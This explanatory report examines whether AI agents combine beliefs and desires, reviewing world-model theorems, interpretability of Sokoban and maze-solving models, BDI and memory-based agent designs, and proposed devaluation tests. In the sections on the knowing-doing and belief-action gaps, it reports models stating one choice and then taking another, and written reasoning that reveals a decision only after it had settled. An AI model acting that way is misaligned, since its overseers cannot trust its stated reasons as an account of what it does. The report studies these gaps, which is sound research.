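Suppose an order arrives the next day with probability 0.8, and the agent handles goals up to depth 101 at least half as well as the best possible agent. The error is then at most √(0.32 / 50), or 0.08. This bound shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or handles deeper goals. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound for the same agent is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

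In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible tasks. In a simplified version, the grocer's agent will place ten orders with the same supplier. It can press a green button, and succeed if at most r of them arrive the next day, or a red button, and succeed if more than r do. It can't influence the deliveries, so the only choice that affects its success is which button to press.

With r = 7, green succeeds with probability 0.32 and red with 0.68. With r = 8, green's probability is 0.62 and red's is 0.38. The best possible agent therefore presses red up to r = 7 and green from r = 8 onwards. An observer who sees it switch at 8 out of 10 can infer that P is about 0.8 without asking the agent about suppliers. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch one step late, at 9, because red is still more than half as good as green when r = 8. Estimates are therefore rougher for less reliable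 agents and finer with more orders.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal for goals it must reach in a single step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on an agent trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however long they trained it, so the guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agent became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the formula predicts.

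*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of their surroundings. For these agents, the failure rate must stay below one half, because an agent allowed to do half as well as possible could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) reached a similar conclusion for partly hidden environments that an observer can restart.

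Cifuentes points out that when the state is hidden, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because goals in his version concern the actual state. In an environment where every state looks the same, the best an agent can do in the proof's tasks is to pick the right button and then move at random. It still needs the right probability in order to pick the right button.

### Whether anything consults the model

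Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode the information needed to simulate the environment. They note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A belief has to guide action, so the theorem leaves open the most important question here, which is whether the agent uses this information to choose its actions.

An agent could consist entirely of a table in which each row pairs a goal and a situation with an action. In the rows for the supplier task, the action is red up to r = 7 and green after that. An engineer could work out the figure 0.8 from where the colour changes, but no row is about deliveries and the agent never uses the figure.

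Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering every goal would be impossibly large. A system of realistic size that handled all of them would almost certainly have to calculate its choices from something more compact. But the proof of the original theorem requires competence only on a small set of about n goals, and a table for those is feasible. The argument for a shared model therefore goes beyond the theorem and depends on how general the agent is and how little it can store.

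Outcome devaluation would not show that the agent uses a table. If the grocer stops wanting crackers and asks for nuts, the agent looks up a different row and acts differently, just as an agent with separate beliefs and desires would. A contingency change is more revealing. Suppose the agent learns that the supplier now delivers only 30 per cent of orders on time. An agent that consults one stored estimate can adjust its choices for crackers, nuts and anything else it buys from that supplier by changing that estimate. With the table, somebody has to rewrite each affected row. An experimenter could tell the agent about the supplier once, in connection with crackers, and then test whether its choices about nuts change too.

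The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, so the method recovers the probabilities of the real environment. If the agent fails because it has false beliefs, the method may not find those beliefs. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

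Some older results have a similar weakness. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they were applying the choice rule with some set of probabilities and values. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to fit beliefs and values in this way even to a system that acts at random, which needn't have learned anything about the world. To find out whether a system contains a model that it uses, one has to look inside the system.

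### Planning in Sokoban networks

Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and a player who doesn't look ahead soon makes the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The training was "model-free", meaning that the network was given no model of the game and no search program. Bush and colleagues trained probes to find concepts that would be useful for planning, watched plans form in the network's activity, and changed what the network did by editing those plans. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time, as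 one would expect if it used that time to plan. The planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once and explores several routes in parallel.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Some groups of units each represent a direction, with one unit for every square. High activity in the "right" group at a square means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. Together, these groups represent a plan as a path of future pushes.

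The network builds the trail with small sets of weights that encode how each push changes a box's position. These weights extend the trail forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When the trail meets a wall, the wall's square gets a negative value, which spreads back along the trail and erases its last few steps so that another route can replace them. Programmers call this backtracking in hand-written search programs.

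This is much closer to the choice rule than a table is. The weights represent what a push does, the activity represents which pushes the network will make, and the target affects the plan because part of the trail grows from it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a learned transition model. The network demonstrably computes with these weights, whereas the theorem doesn't show that an agent computes with its probabilities. But the network only ever had one kind of goal, so these results don't establish whether it could use the same weights for a new kind, such as clearing all the boxes out of a corridor.

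### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues did a similar study of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the mazes mentioned earlier. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open rooms to dense mazes without loops. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 mazes and stopped a run once it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route. On average, 97 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest route in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. The share was 100 per cent in open rooms but only two thirds in mazes without loops.

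A small network trained as a probe correctly classified about 70 per cent of squares as wall, open space, agent or goal, using the model's activity just before it started reasoning. This probe did best on mazes of 11 by 11 squares, where it reached 76 per cent and a linear probe reached only 39 per cent. The decoded maps were blurred. They usually showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right areas, but often on several neighbouring squares at once, and many walls were missing.

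Another probe was designed to decode the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time using activity from after the reasoning, compared with 42 per cent using activity from before. It decoded the first five moves together best from activity before the reasoning, but got all five right only 7 per cent of the time. Blind guessing would do so about once in a thousand attempts, but a probe could beat that just by picking up on the fact that routes often repeat the same move several times in a row. The model seems to have represented its route roughly at first and then its next step more precisely. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent over the same period.

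The model's tendency to move towards useless keys is harder to reconcile with the choice rule, since fetching one could never shorten the route. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

The model may have gone for the key because training taught it to associate keys with progress, but the prompt may also have influenced it. The prompt included long instructions for collecting a key and opening a door, with emphasis on getting the key first. A model that treats these instructions as hints about what the maze requires could go for the key without valuing keys. Repeating the test with no mention of doors in the prompt, or with a statement that the key is worthless, would help to separate these explanations.

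### How much the decoded map explains

The two averages given earlier, 82.5 per cent of all moves and 57.9 per cent of mistaken moves that were right by the decoded map, need a closer look. The results that Arghal and colleagues give for each maze size allow a rough breakdown of every hundred moves, with each size counted equally:

| | Right by the decoded map | Wrong by the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
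| Right in the real maze | 74 | 13 |
| Wrong in the real maze | 8 | 5 |

The map accounts for eight of the thirteen mistakes. (This is a little more than 57.9 per cent because the map explained a larger share of the mistakes in larger mazes, which also had more mistakes.) But thirteen correct moves are wrong according to the map, so the real maze predicts the model's moves better than the map that supposedly guided them. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as right, so some improvement was inevitable.

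They give no figure for chance, and the right one depends on the maze. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is correct, so there are three possible mistakes. If the decoded map recommends one of these three, a mistake chosen at random would match it a third of the time. If the map recommends the correct move, no mistake can match it. In an open area, two moves are often correct. If the map then recommends one correct move and one of the two mistakes, a mistake chosen at random would match it half the time.

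So 57.9 per cent is higher than random mistakes would usually produce, but not by a wide margin. In mazes without loops, the figure was only 37.4 per cent, close to a third. The chance rate in those mazes could be lower than a third, because the best move on the map is often the correct one, or higher, because a map with missing walls may have two best moves.

Blind choice may also be the wrong comparison, because the model's mistakes probably weren't random. The decoded map has the goal in about the right place but lacks many walls, so the best route on it tends to head straight for the goal. A model that simply moved towards the goal, without using a map, would make the same mistakes, and they would look like correct moves on the decoded map. A fairer test would compare the decoded map with a copy of the real maze that had the same number of walls removed at random. If the decoded map explained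 more of the mistakes than this copy did, the particular errors in the decoded map would seem to matter.

Editing the model's activity could settle the question more directly, but here it gave little support. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small mazes that differed only in where the agent or the goal stood, chosen so that the correct moves differed. They then replaced the model's activity on one maze with its activity on the other. Replacing the activity at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it at every layer at once did change the move, if they did so on the text of the maze or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the text of a maze is almost the same as showing it the other maze. The result therefore confirms that the model's choice depends on the maze, but it doesn't identify a map that the model uses to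 choose its move.

### Mazes with fog

The model's input included the whole maze at every step, so it never had to remember anything. The study therefore tested how the model acts on its current input, not whether it stores a belief and uses it later.

Arghal and colleagues tried mazes in which squares stayed hidden until the model came within three squares of them. Once revealed, a square stayed visible, and the model also received a record of its earlier moves. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B revisited the same squares, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model when they tested it, didn't walk into walls but otherwise had the same problems. Both models' written reasoning focused on the next step and almost never mentioned where they had been.

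More recent models may do better, but the result suggests that a model needs both to have a record and to use it when comparing its options.

### Stating one choice and making another

A model may write down the correct choice and then not take it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, call this the knowing-doing gap. They tested language models on tic-tac-toe and on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several levers with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new levers against using the best one found so far. The models tended to settle on a lever too early and to repeat whichever actions appeared most often in their context. Reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap.

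*PaperGuide* (2026), a study of small models trained to read research papers, includes a version of the bandit test. The model has to calculate a score for each of three levers, which determines the best choice, and then pick one. In 64 problems of 50 steps each, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct worked out the best lever on 13.7 per cent of steps, and picked it on only 41.6 per cent of those. The trained model worked it out on 16.5 per cent of steps and picked it on 50.3 per cent of those. Picking at random would match the best lever a third of the time, so a correct calculation made little difference to the untrained model's choice. Both models are small by current standards, and the figures are weak evidence of how often large models fail to act on a correct calculation.

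In a follow-up to the maze study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B in a single maze with a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly identified the wall when asked separately. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common this is. The answers also came from a separate run, as Okcu and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may not have used the information when it chose its move.

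They also measured the gap in terms of the choice rule. They took the state of the maze from probes and estimated how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the score of the best available move minus the score of the move that the model actually made:

gap = maxₐ E[V(result of a)] − E[V(result of the chosen move)]

Here E is the average over the states that are possible according to the probes. The gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.27 after reasoning. But the probes were worse at locating the agent after reasoning, so the model seems to have chosen more consistently without representing the maze more accurately.

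These numbers depend heavily on the estimated values. Okcu and colleagues used them to predict the model's moves, and were right for only 29 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. If the estimate is poor, a large gap may mean only that the researchers misjudged the model's values.

Their results on the reasoning are clearer. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the model also stated a final choice in its reasoning, and in all but one of them its preference had settled before that statement, usually about 500 tokens earlier. An observer reading the reasoning would therefore have learned of the decision well after the model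 had settled on it.

The written reasoning does affect which move the model prefers. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one maze and the start of its reasoning about another situation, it mostly preferred the move that went with that reasoning. They also inserted a single sentence stating that the second-best move was correct. This changed the model's preference every time when its confidence in the move it would eventually make had been below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time when its confidence had been at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence rarely had any effect.

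Edits to internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a random push of the same size did. Replacing all the activity over the last twelve tokens of reasoning worked in about a fifth of cases. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might succeed, but so far researchers can most easily change what this model does by editing its written reasoning.

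The text a model writes can differ from its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about its surroundings as it reasoned, for example whether there was a wall to its left. In 682 cases where its preferred move changed, the correctness of its answers changed in only 14. The model was mostly changing its mind about what to do without correcting any mistake about where things were. It may have been working out consequences it had missed, which would be sensible, or wavering between moves for no good reason. In 161 of the 682 cases, it went from a correct move to a wrong one, and in 66 of those, all its answers about the maze were right.

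A model like this could correctly report to the grocer that supplier A is closed, explain that supplier B is therefore the better choice, and then send the order to A. It might compare the options incorrectly, have a competing tendency such as a habit of using A, or choose the supplier in a last step that doesn't depend on the explanation. An engineer could start investigating by changing only the sentence about which supplier is closed and checking whether the order changes.

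## Designs that combine the parts

Engineers can edit a sentence of a model's reasoning to study how a finished system gets from what it knows to what it does. A designer can decide this before the system is built. The four designs below all connect beliefs to desires, but they differ in how much of the work they leave to a trained network, from almost none in the oldest to almost all in the newest.

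### The belief-desire-intention program

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that in daily life people need intentions, which are plans they have committed to, as well as beliefs and desires. According to *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey, the plans Bratman describes are partial, so people can fill in the details later. They contain smaller plans, and they last over time, so earlier decisions limit later ones. For example, a woman who has set out to buy crackers doesn't keep reconsidering on the way whether to buy nuts instead.

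Engineers used this idea to write belief-desire-intention programs, or BDI programs. Rao and Georgeff (1995) started from a logical theory of the three attitudes and simplified it until they had an interpreter that could run in practice. They also describe an air-traffic management system called OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport. In working programs of this kind, as Rao (1996) points out, the three attitudes are just data structures, mainly because proving theorems in the full logic is so complex. For a robot that fetches crackers, the control loop would look roughly like this:

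```
beliefs    = what the robot knows at the start
goals      = {cracker in the tray}
intentions = none

repeat:
    events     = new sensor readings and messages
    beliefs    = revise(beliefs, events)
    goals      = revise(goals, events)
    options    = plans in the library that serve a goal
                 and whose conditions hold in beliefs
    intentions = intentions + deliberate(options)
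    carry out the next step of one intention
    drop goals and intentions that have succeeded
    drop goals and intentions that have become impossible
```

Suppose the library contains the plan "if a box holds a cracker, go to the box, open it and take the cracker". The robot adopts this plan once it believes the red box holds a cracker. If the owner deletes the goal, the robot drops the intention, so it should pass an outcome devaluation test easily.

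A contingency change is harder for the robot to handle. The plan includes opening the box because a programmer knew that this gives access to the food, but the program may not contain that fact. If someone glues the lid shut, the robot registers that the plan failed, but it may choose the same plan next time because the plan's condition still holds. To adapt, it would need a belief such as "the red box opens" and a plan that depends on that belief.

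The designer also has to decide how often the robot should reconsider its intentions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between stability and responsiveness. Deliberating after every step makes the robot slow, but a robot that never reconsiders will keep walking to where a box was, even after seeing somebody carry it away.

### Written memories, goals and plans

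Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave a language model most of the work that a BDI programmer does by hand. They created 25 simulated villagers and described each one in a paragraph covering things like occupation and relationships. One villager also started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. For each villager, a program keeps a "memory stream", a dated list of sentences about what the villager has observed. The list soon becomes too long for the model's context, so the program scores every memory and passes on the best ones:

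score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scales each part to between 0 and 1. It multiplies recency by 0.995 for every hour since it last retrieved the memory. Importance comes from the model's rating, which was 2 out of 10 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation.

After enough important events, the model writes general conclusions, which are added to the same list. It also writes a plan for the day, breaks it down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and can rewrite the rest of it after a surprise. Without a plan, a villager would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because it has no appetite that fades with eating. The plan stops it from eating again, as fullness would in an animal.

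The villagers can have false beliefs, because each has its own map of the village and the program updates the map only where the villager goes. The scoring rule can also keep a false belief in use, because it measures recency from the last retrieval. An old note that the cracker is in the red box keeps a high recency score if the villager looks it up every morning. After someone moves the cracker, the old note and the new one may both appear in the context.

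Later systems have the same general form, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, writes as two equations. In words:

action = π(input, what the program reads from memory, active goals)  
new memory = U(old memory, input, action, result, reward)

Here π is usually the language model, and U is the procedure that maintains the memory. A good U merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. ReasoningBank, a 2025 successor, saves general lessons from earlier tasks instead of full records of them. Because the goals are a separate input, an engineer can change a goal without changing the memory.

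### A learned world model with a separate cost

A third approach is to train one part of a system to predict the results of actions and another to score them. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a world model that predicts how each action will change its internal state and reward. Two other networks, the critic and the actor, train on sequences that this model generates. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

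When the trained system plays, though, the actor outputs each action directly and doesn't look ahead. If an engineer changed the reward predictor so that diamonds were worth nothing, the actor would keep digging for them until it had trained on newly generated sequences. To stop, it would need more training but no new experience of diamonds, which puts it somewhere between a rat that stops pressing at once and a rat that keeps pressing out of habit.

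In Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machines, the system searches for a plan when it has to choose what to do. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. The designers fix part of the cost, as evolution fixed hunger and pain, and the system learns the rest. A change in the cost can therefore change the system's next choice.

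Researchers at Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They gave a robot arm a picture of the result they wanted, and the system chose the movements whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture. The arm could pick up and place objects in laboratories where none of the training data had been collected. The picture functions much like a desire, since someone can replace it without retraining anything, but it can only specify outcomes that can be photographed.

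*Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) combines both ways of choosing in a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. While the agent learned by reinforcement to run to the exits, it also learned to predict what it would see. The researchers then gave it pictures of goals that had played no explicit part in the reward training, and it reached them in 97 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the goal.

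These systems are weaker at revising their predictions about what actions do. A new observation updates the agent's present state immediately, but these predictions generally change only with further training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews methods that each provide part of a solution. It finds that they do not yet combine into one agent that keeps revising its predictions as it acts and retains what is still true, without a signal that the task has changed.

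### A language model trained on tool tasks

The fourth design is a language model whose network combines whatever beliefs and desires it has, with no separate part for either. Engineers give the model tasks that require tools, and reinforce the runs whose results pass a program's check, such as a set of software tests. Plaat and colleagues list this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, among the later steps of training.

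This training does not guarantee that the instruction will determine the action. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took recorded situations from three text environments (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop) and replaced the task with one that made the recorded action wrong. For example, the history and the product page might point to a blue item while the new task asks for a red one. They fine-tuned seven open models on recorded runs and counted how often each model still chose the old action. In most settings, the count rose during training. One model, Qwen3-4B, also chose the old action more often after reinforcement learning than before.

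This resembles Adams's rats, which stopped responding to devaluation after long training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can predict the recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence, and that training rewards both equally. To favour checking the task, they compare how badly the model predicts the same response under two different tasks:

ratio = loss with the wrong task / loss with the right task

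As an invented example, suppose the losses start at 1.0 and 0.5, a ratio of 2, and training lowers them to 0.22 and 0.20, a ratio of 1.1. The model then assigns the response almost the same probability whichever task it is given. Liu and colleagues add a penalty whenever the ratio falls below its starting value. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent, so the problem is partly due to training and is not a fixed limit of the design.

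Reinforcement can also produce preferences that depend on the order of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on one goal after another had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never trained on. If two successive goals shared a feature, the shared feature's value grew and kept the new feature's value from growing as much, so reversing the stages could change what the agent preferred at the end. An engineer can't change one desire in such a network simply by deleting an entry.

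| Design | Beliefs | Desires | How each is revised | What joins them | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI program | List of facts | List of goals | Code adds and deletes entries | Hand-written plans | Cases and effects that nobody wrote down |
| Agent with written notes | Notes, plus the model's weights | Goals in a file or description | The program saves new notes; someone edits the goals | The model reads both and writes a plan | Old notes return; the model may follow other cues |
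| World model and cost | Present state and learned predictions | Cost, reward or goal picture | Observation updates the state, training the predictions; someone changes the cost | Search, or an actor trained on predictions | Wrong predictions; an actor that lags behind the cost |
| Model trained on tool tasks | Weights and context | Instruction and trained tendencies | New text changes the context, training the weights | Computation inside the network | Habits from training override the instruction |

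### Whether written notes govern action

The second design looks the easiest to interpret, because anyone can read its files. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that these files hold working beliefs and desires. The agent's program records observations as beliefs, then has the language model form a plan from the beliefs and desires on file. In this way, they write, the architecture "gives these beliefs, desires, plans, and observations their functional roles". The villager who intended to hold a party invited the others and decorated the café, and the party took place. This would be hard to explain without mentioning the goal in her description.

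A program could store the opposite of each task in a file and reverse it when reading. The file would then contain "do not fetch a cracker", and the robot would fetch one. This is not much of a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because an observer just has to read the file together with the program that uses it.

A more serious objection is that the program controls which text reaches the model but not what the model does with it. The model may act on associations it learned from other text in training. Arghal and colleagues' maze agent, for example, often collected useless keys, which it would not have done if its notes and goals had fully determined its actions.

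Liu and colleagues tested this for desire by replacing the task with "xxxx" and changing nothing else. The prompt allowed the model to ask for clarification, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81 per cent of its responses in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop. In the household, it acted almost every time the situation suggested a next step, such as putting an object on a shelf after carrying it there, and 29 per cent of the time when a choice was still open.

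Acting without a task may be sensible, since a person holding a book beside a shelf can guess what she was asked to do. It doesn't show that the model would ignore a clear instruction. The results with replaced tasks are better evidence of that, but Liu and colleagues tracked them in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, not in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

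In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited agents' saved notes about the world and checked whether the agents' success changed. Agents did much worse on most tasks when the researchers emptied full records of earlier runs or replaced them with irrelevant ones. The same edits to summarised lessons usually made little difference.

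ReasoningBank's agents get only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing their words with strings of special characters had hardly any effect. Having a block of text there seems to have helped, whatever it contained. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents make little use of lessons: many lessons are vague, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved text, and the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks.

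A vague lesson like "check your work" is a poor test of belief, because reversing it may not change which action is best. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) used specific facts that an agent could learn only in an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. Agents never succeeded at tasks that depended on these facts without memory, but in the easiest version they succeeded at least 55 per cent of the time with every type of memory tested. A note can therefore guide action when the agent has no other way to get the fact.

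The agents had more trouble with facts that had changed. With a memory that retrieved similar passages, success ranged from 35 to 70 per cent across three domains, compared with 75 to 100 per cent for a store that overwrote old values. The retrieved text included the latest value in 55 of the relevant episodes, but an automatic check found that the agent (based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model) acted on it in only 30, so having the correct value in memory was not enough to make it the agent's working belief. Mishra and Mishra say the agents ignored what they held. In some of the other 25 episodes, though, the agent may have acted on an outdated value retrieved alongside the new one, and the check also missed some correct uses.

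Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are therefore right about what the architecture is for, but whether a given note plays its role also depends on the model. A designer can make notes play their roles more reliably by moving part of the process into ordinary code. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* proposes letting a model suggest beliefs and plans while explicit rules decide which ones the agent adopts and when it drops them. In NatBDI, a hybrid that *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, a separate language component checks whether the agent's stored beliefs imply a plan's conditions before the agent may select it. This component can also make mistakes, but it can block a fluent plan that conflicts with the stored beliefs.

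### A robot that fetches crackers

A robot of this kind could have four parts: a store of beliefs with their sources and times, a model of what each action does, a store of goals with their values, and a program that compares plans. A language model could turn camera images and messages into entries in the stores, but it would not choose the action. Suppose the owner has assigned a value of 10 to a cracker being in the tray, and each trip subtracts 1 from a plan's value and each box opened subtracts 0.5.

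The robot sees somebody put a cracker in the red box on the table. It stores two separate beliefs, that the red box is on the table (probability 0.98) and that the cracker is in the red box (0.95). Going to the table and opening the box should get it the cracker with probability 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93, so the plan scores 0.93 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.8. Staying put scores 0, so the robot goes to the table.

When the robot arrives, the table is bare. It lowers its probability that the box is on the table to nearly zero but has no reason to doubt that the cracker is still in the box. Earlier observations suggest that a box missing from the table is on the shelf 60 per cent of the time and on the floor 40 per cent. If we ignore the chance to try the other place afterwards, the shelf scores 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 1.5 = 4.2 and the floor 2.3. The robot goes to the shelf and sees the red box there.

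| What has happened | Where the box is | Cracker in the box | Value of a cracker | Best next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracker goes into the box | Table, 0.98 | 0.95 | 10 | Go to the table (7.8) |
| Table is bare | Shelf, 0.6; floor, 0.4 | 0.95 | 10 | Go to the shelf (4.2) |
| Box is on the shelf | Shelf, about 1 | 0.95 | 10 | Open the box (9.0) |
| A message recalls the crackers | Shelf, about 1 | 0.95 | 0 | Stop (0) |

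The recall arrives just before the robot opens the lid. Opening the box now has a net value of −0.5, so the robot stops, although it is as sure as before that there is a cracker inside. If the owner then asks it to throw recalled crackers away, the robot can use the same belief about where the cracker is for a different goal.

The other designs could fail at different points. A BDI program might stop at the bare table unless someone had written a plan for searching. An agent with written notes might return to the table because it retrieved an old note. An actor trained like DreamerV3's could open the box even after the recall, and so might a language model for which opening a box is the usual next step.

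### Changing one belief or one desire

The robot's designer can read its stores, but the same changes would test a system whose stores nobody can read. In each test, the experimenter changes one thing and predicts which choices should change and which should not.

| The experimenter changes | What stays the same | Prediction if beliefs and desires are separable | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
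| The value of crackers, in a message that mentions no tool | What each tool delivers | Fewer cracker orders, as many nut orders | Cracker orders continue, or all orders fall |
| Which tool delivers which food | The value of both foods | Each food ordered with the other tool | The agent uses the old tool |
| One note about where crackers are | The goal and all other notes | The agent looks in the new place, for any purpose | It looks in the old place, or only one task changes |
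| Where a corridor leads, shown only inside the corridor | The door to the corridor, and all values | A different first door | The agent changes doors only after walking the whole route again |

For the first test, an agent could spend several rounds learning that one tool brings crackers and another brings nuts. It would then read about the recall in an unrelated message. In the final rounds neither tool would report a result, as in the rat experiments. In a second group of runs, the agent would read about a recall of some other product, to check whether any recall makes it order less. The experimenter should use invented foods and tools, because language models' training data includes material about Adams and Dickinson's work.

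She should also offer the agent crackers directly. If it accepts them, the message did not change their value, so continued orders are not evidence of habit. She could look for an effect of overtraining by repeating the test on copies of the agent saved early and late in reinforcement learning.

The corridor test catches a type of learner that the first test misses. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, in which a learner stores how often each starting point leads to each later state, without storing the steps between. It calculates the value of a starting point s as

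V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, with distant visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there. Suppose the left door has led to crackers nine times in ten. If crackers lose their value, R changes and the learner avoids the door immediately. If the corridor behind the door now leads to nuts, and the learner finds this out by being put down inside the corridor, its stored figure for the door is still out of date. It has separate information about outcomes and their value, but it can't work out a route from the steps.

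*Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes a careful way to run the third test. The researchers assign a random outcome to a decision of known quality and have a model write a lesson from it. Other runs of the same model then make a choice using identical evidence, and only the memory item they receive differs. Any difference in their choices must come from that item or from random variation, which repeated runs can measure.

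An agent can have a model and still fail a devaluation test. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (2022) simulated learners that used a model of the task but, after long training, kept working for a devalued outcome. The paper attributes this to how the learners infer which situation they are in. Like the rats, the simulated learners rejected the outcome when they could consume it directly. A language agent might treat a recall notice as part of a different situation from its ordering task. An experimenter who suspects this could repeat the notice when the agent is about to order.

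### The tests that researchers have run

No published study appears to have tested a language-model agent with the classic devaluation procedure. Researchers have run such tests on simulated learners, as in the 2022 study, but mainly to explain animal behavior.

Liu and colleagues' replaced tasks come closest to devaluation, but they change the whole instruction, whereas devaluation would keep the instruction and make its result worthless. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, examined what agents managing a simulated share portfolio said their goal was after the researchers had switched it. Models that stated the wrong goal almost always gave a mixture of the old and the new. These statements are weaker evidence than the agents' purchases, but they suggest that a new goal doesn't always fully replace an old one.

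*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) studied contingency more directly, though during training. It started with two identical copies of a small language model playing a game with two buttons. One copy's rewards depended mostly on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Over eight pairs, the copies with control produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and their partners in 634. The copies with control also improved faster on a later task in all eight pairs, by about 4 percentage points on average. This shows that training responds to whether an action produces a reward. To test an agent for contingency, researchers would have to change the link between action and reward after training and see whether the agent changes its choice.

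*CogBench* (2024) gives language models a task that psychologists use on people to separate means-end selection from cached values. The first choice is between two options. Each usually leads to a different place but sometimes leads to the other one, and both places may hold treasure. If an option leads to treasure in the less likely place, someone who only repeats rewarded choices will pick that option again, while someone who uses the structure of the task should switch to the option that usually leads there. The task tests whether a model uses information about where its actions lead, but not whether it adjusts when an outcome loses its value, because the treasure never does.

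### What the combination requires

By the definitions this report has used, an agent that acts on beliefs and desires needs the following:

- a state that represents how things are, can be wrong, and changes with the evidence;
- information about what its actions lead to;
- a state that ranks outcomes and can change while its information stays the same;
- a process that chooses actions by using all of these;
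- some way to act and to find out what happened.

A language model alone lacks the last of these. A chick that chases a retreating food cup seems to lack the second, and so may a simple BDI program, if only its programmer has it.

Other features help without being necessary. Memory that outlasts a task lets an agent keep what it has learned, but someone with severe amnesia can still see a cracker, want it and reach for it. The agent does need to remember a fact for as long as the action takes, which can be hard for a model in a foggy maze. Committing to a plan means the agent deliberates less, and written notes make it easier to inspect.

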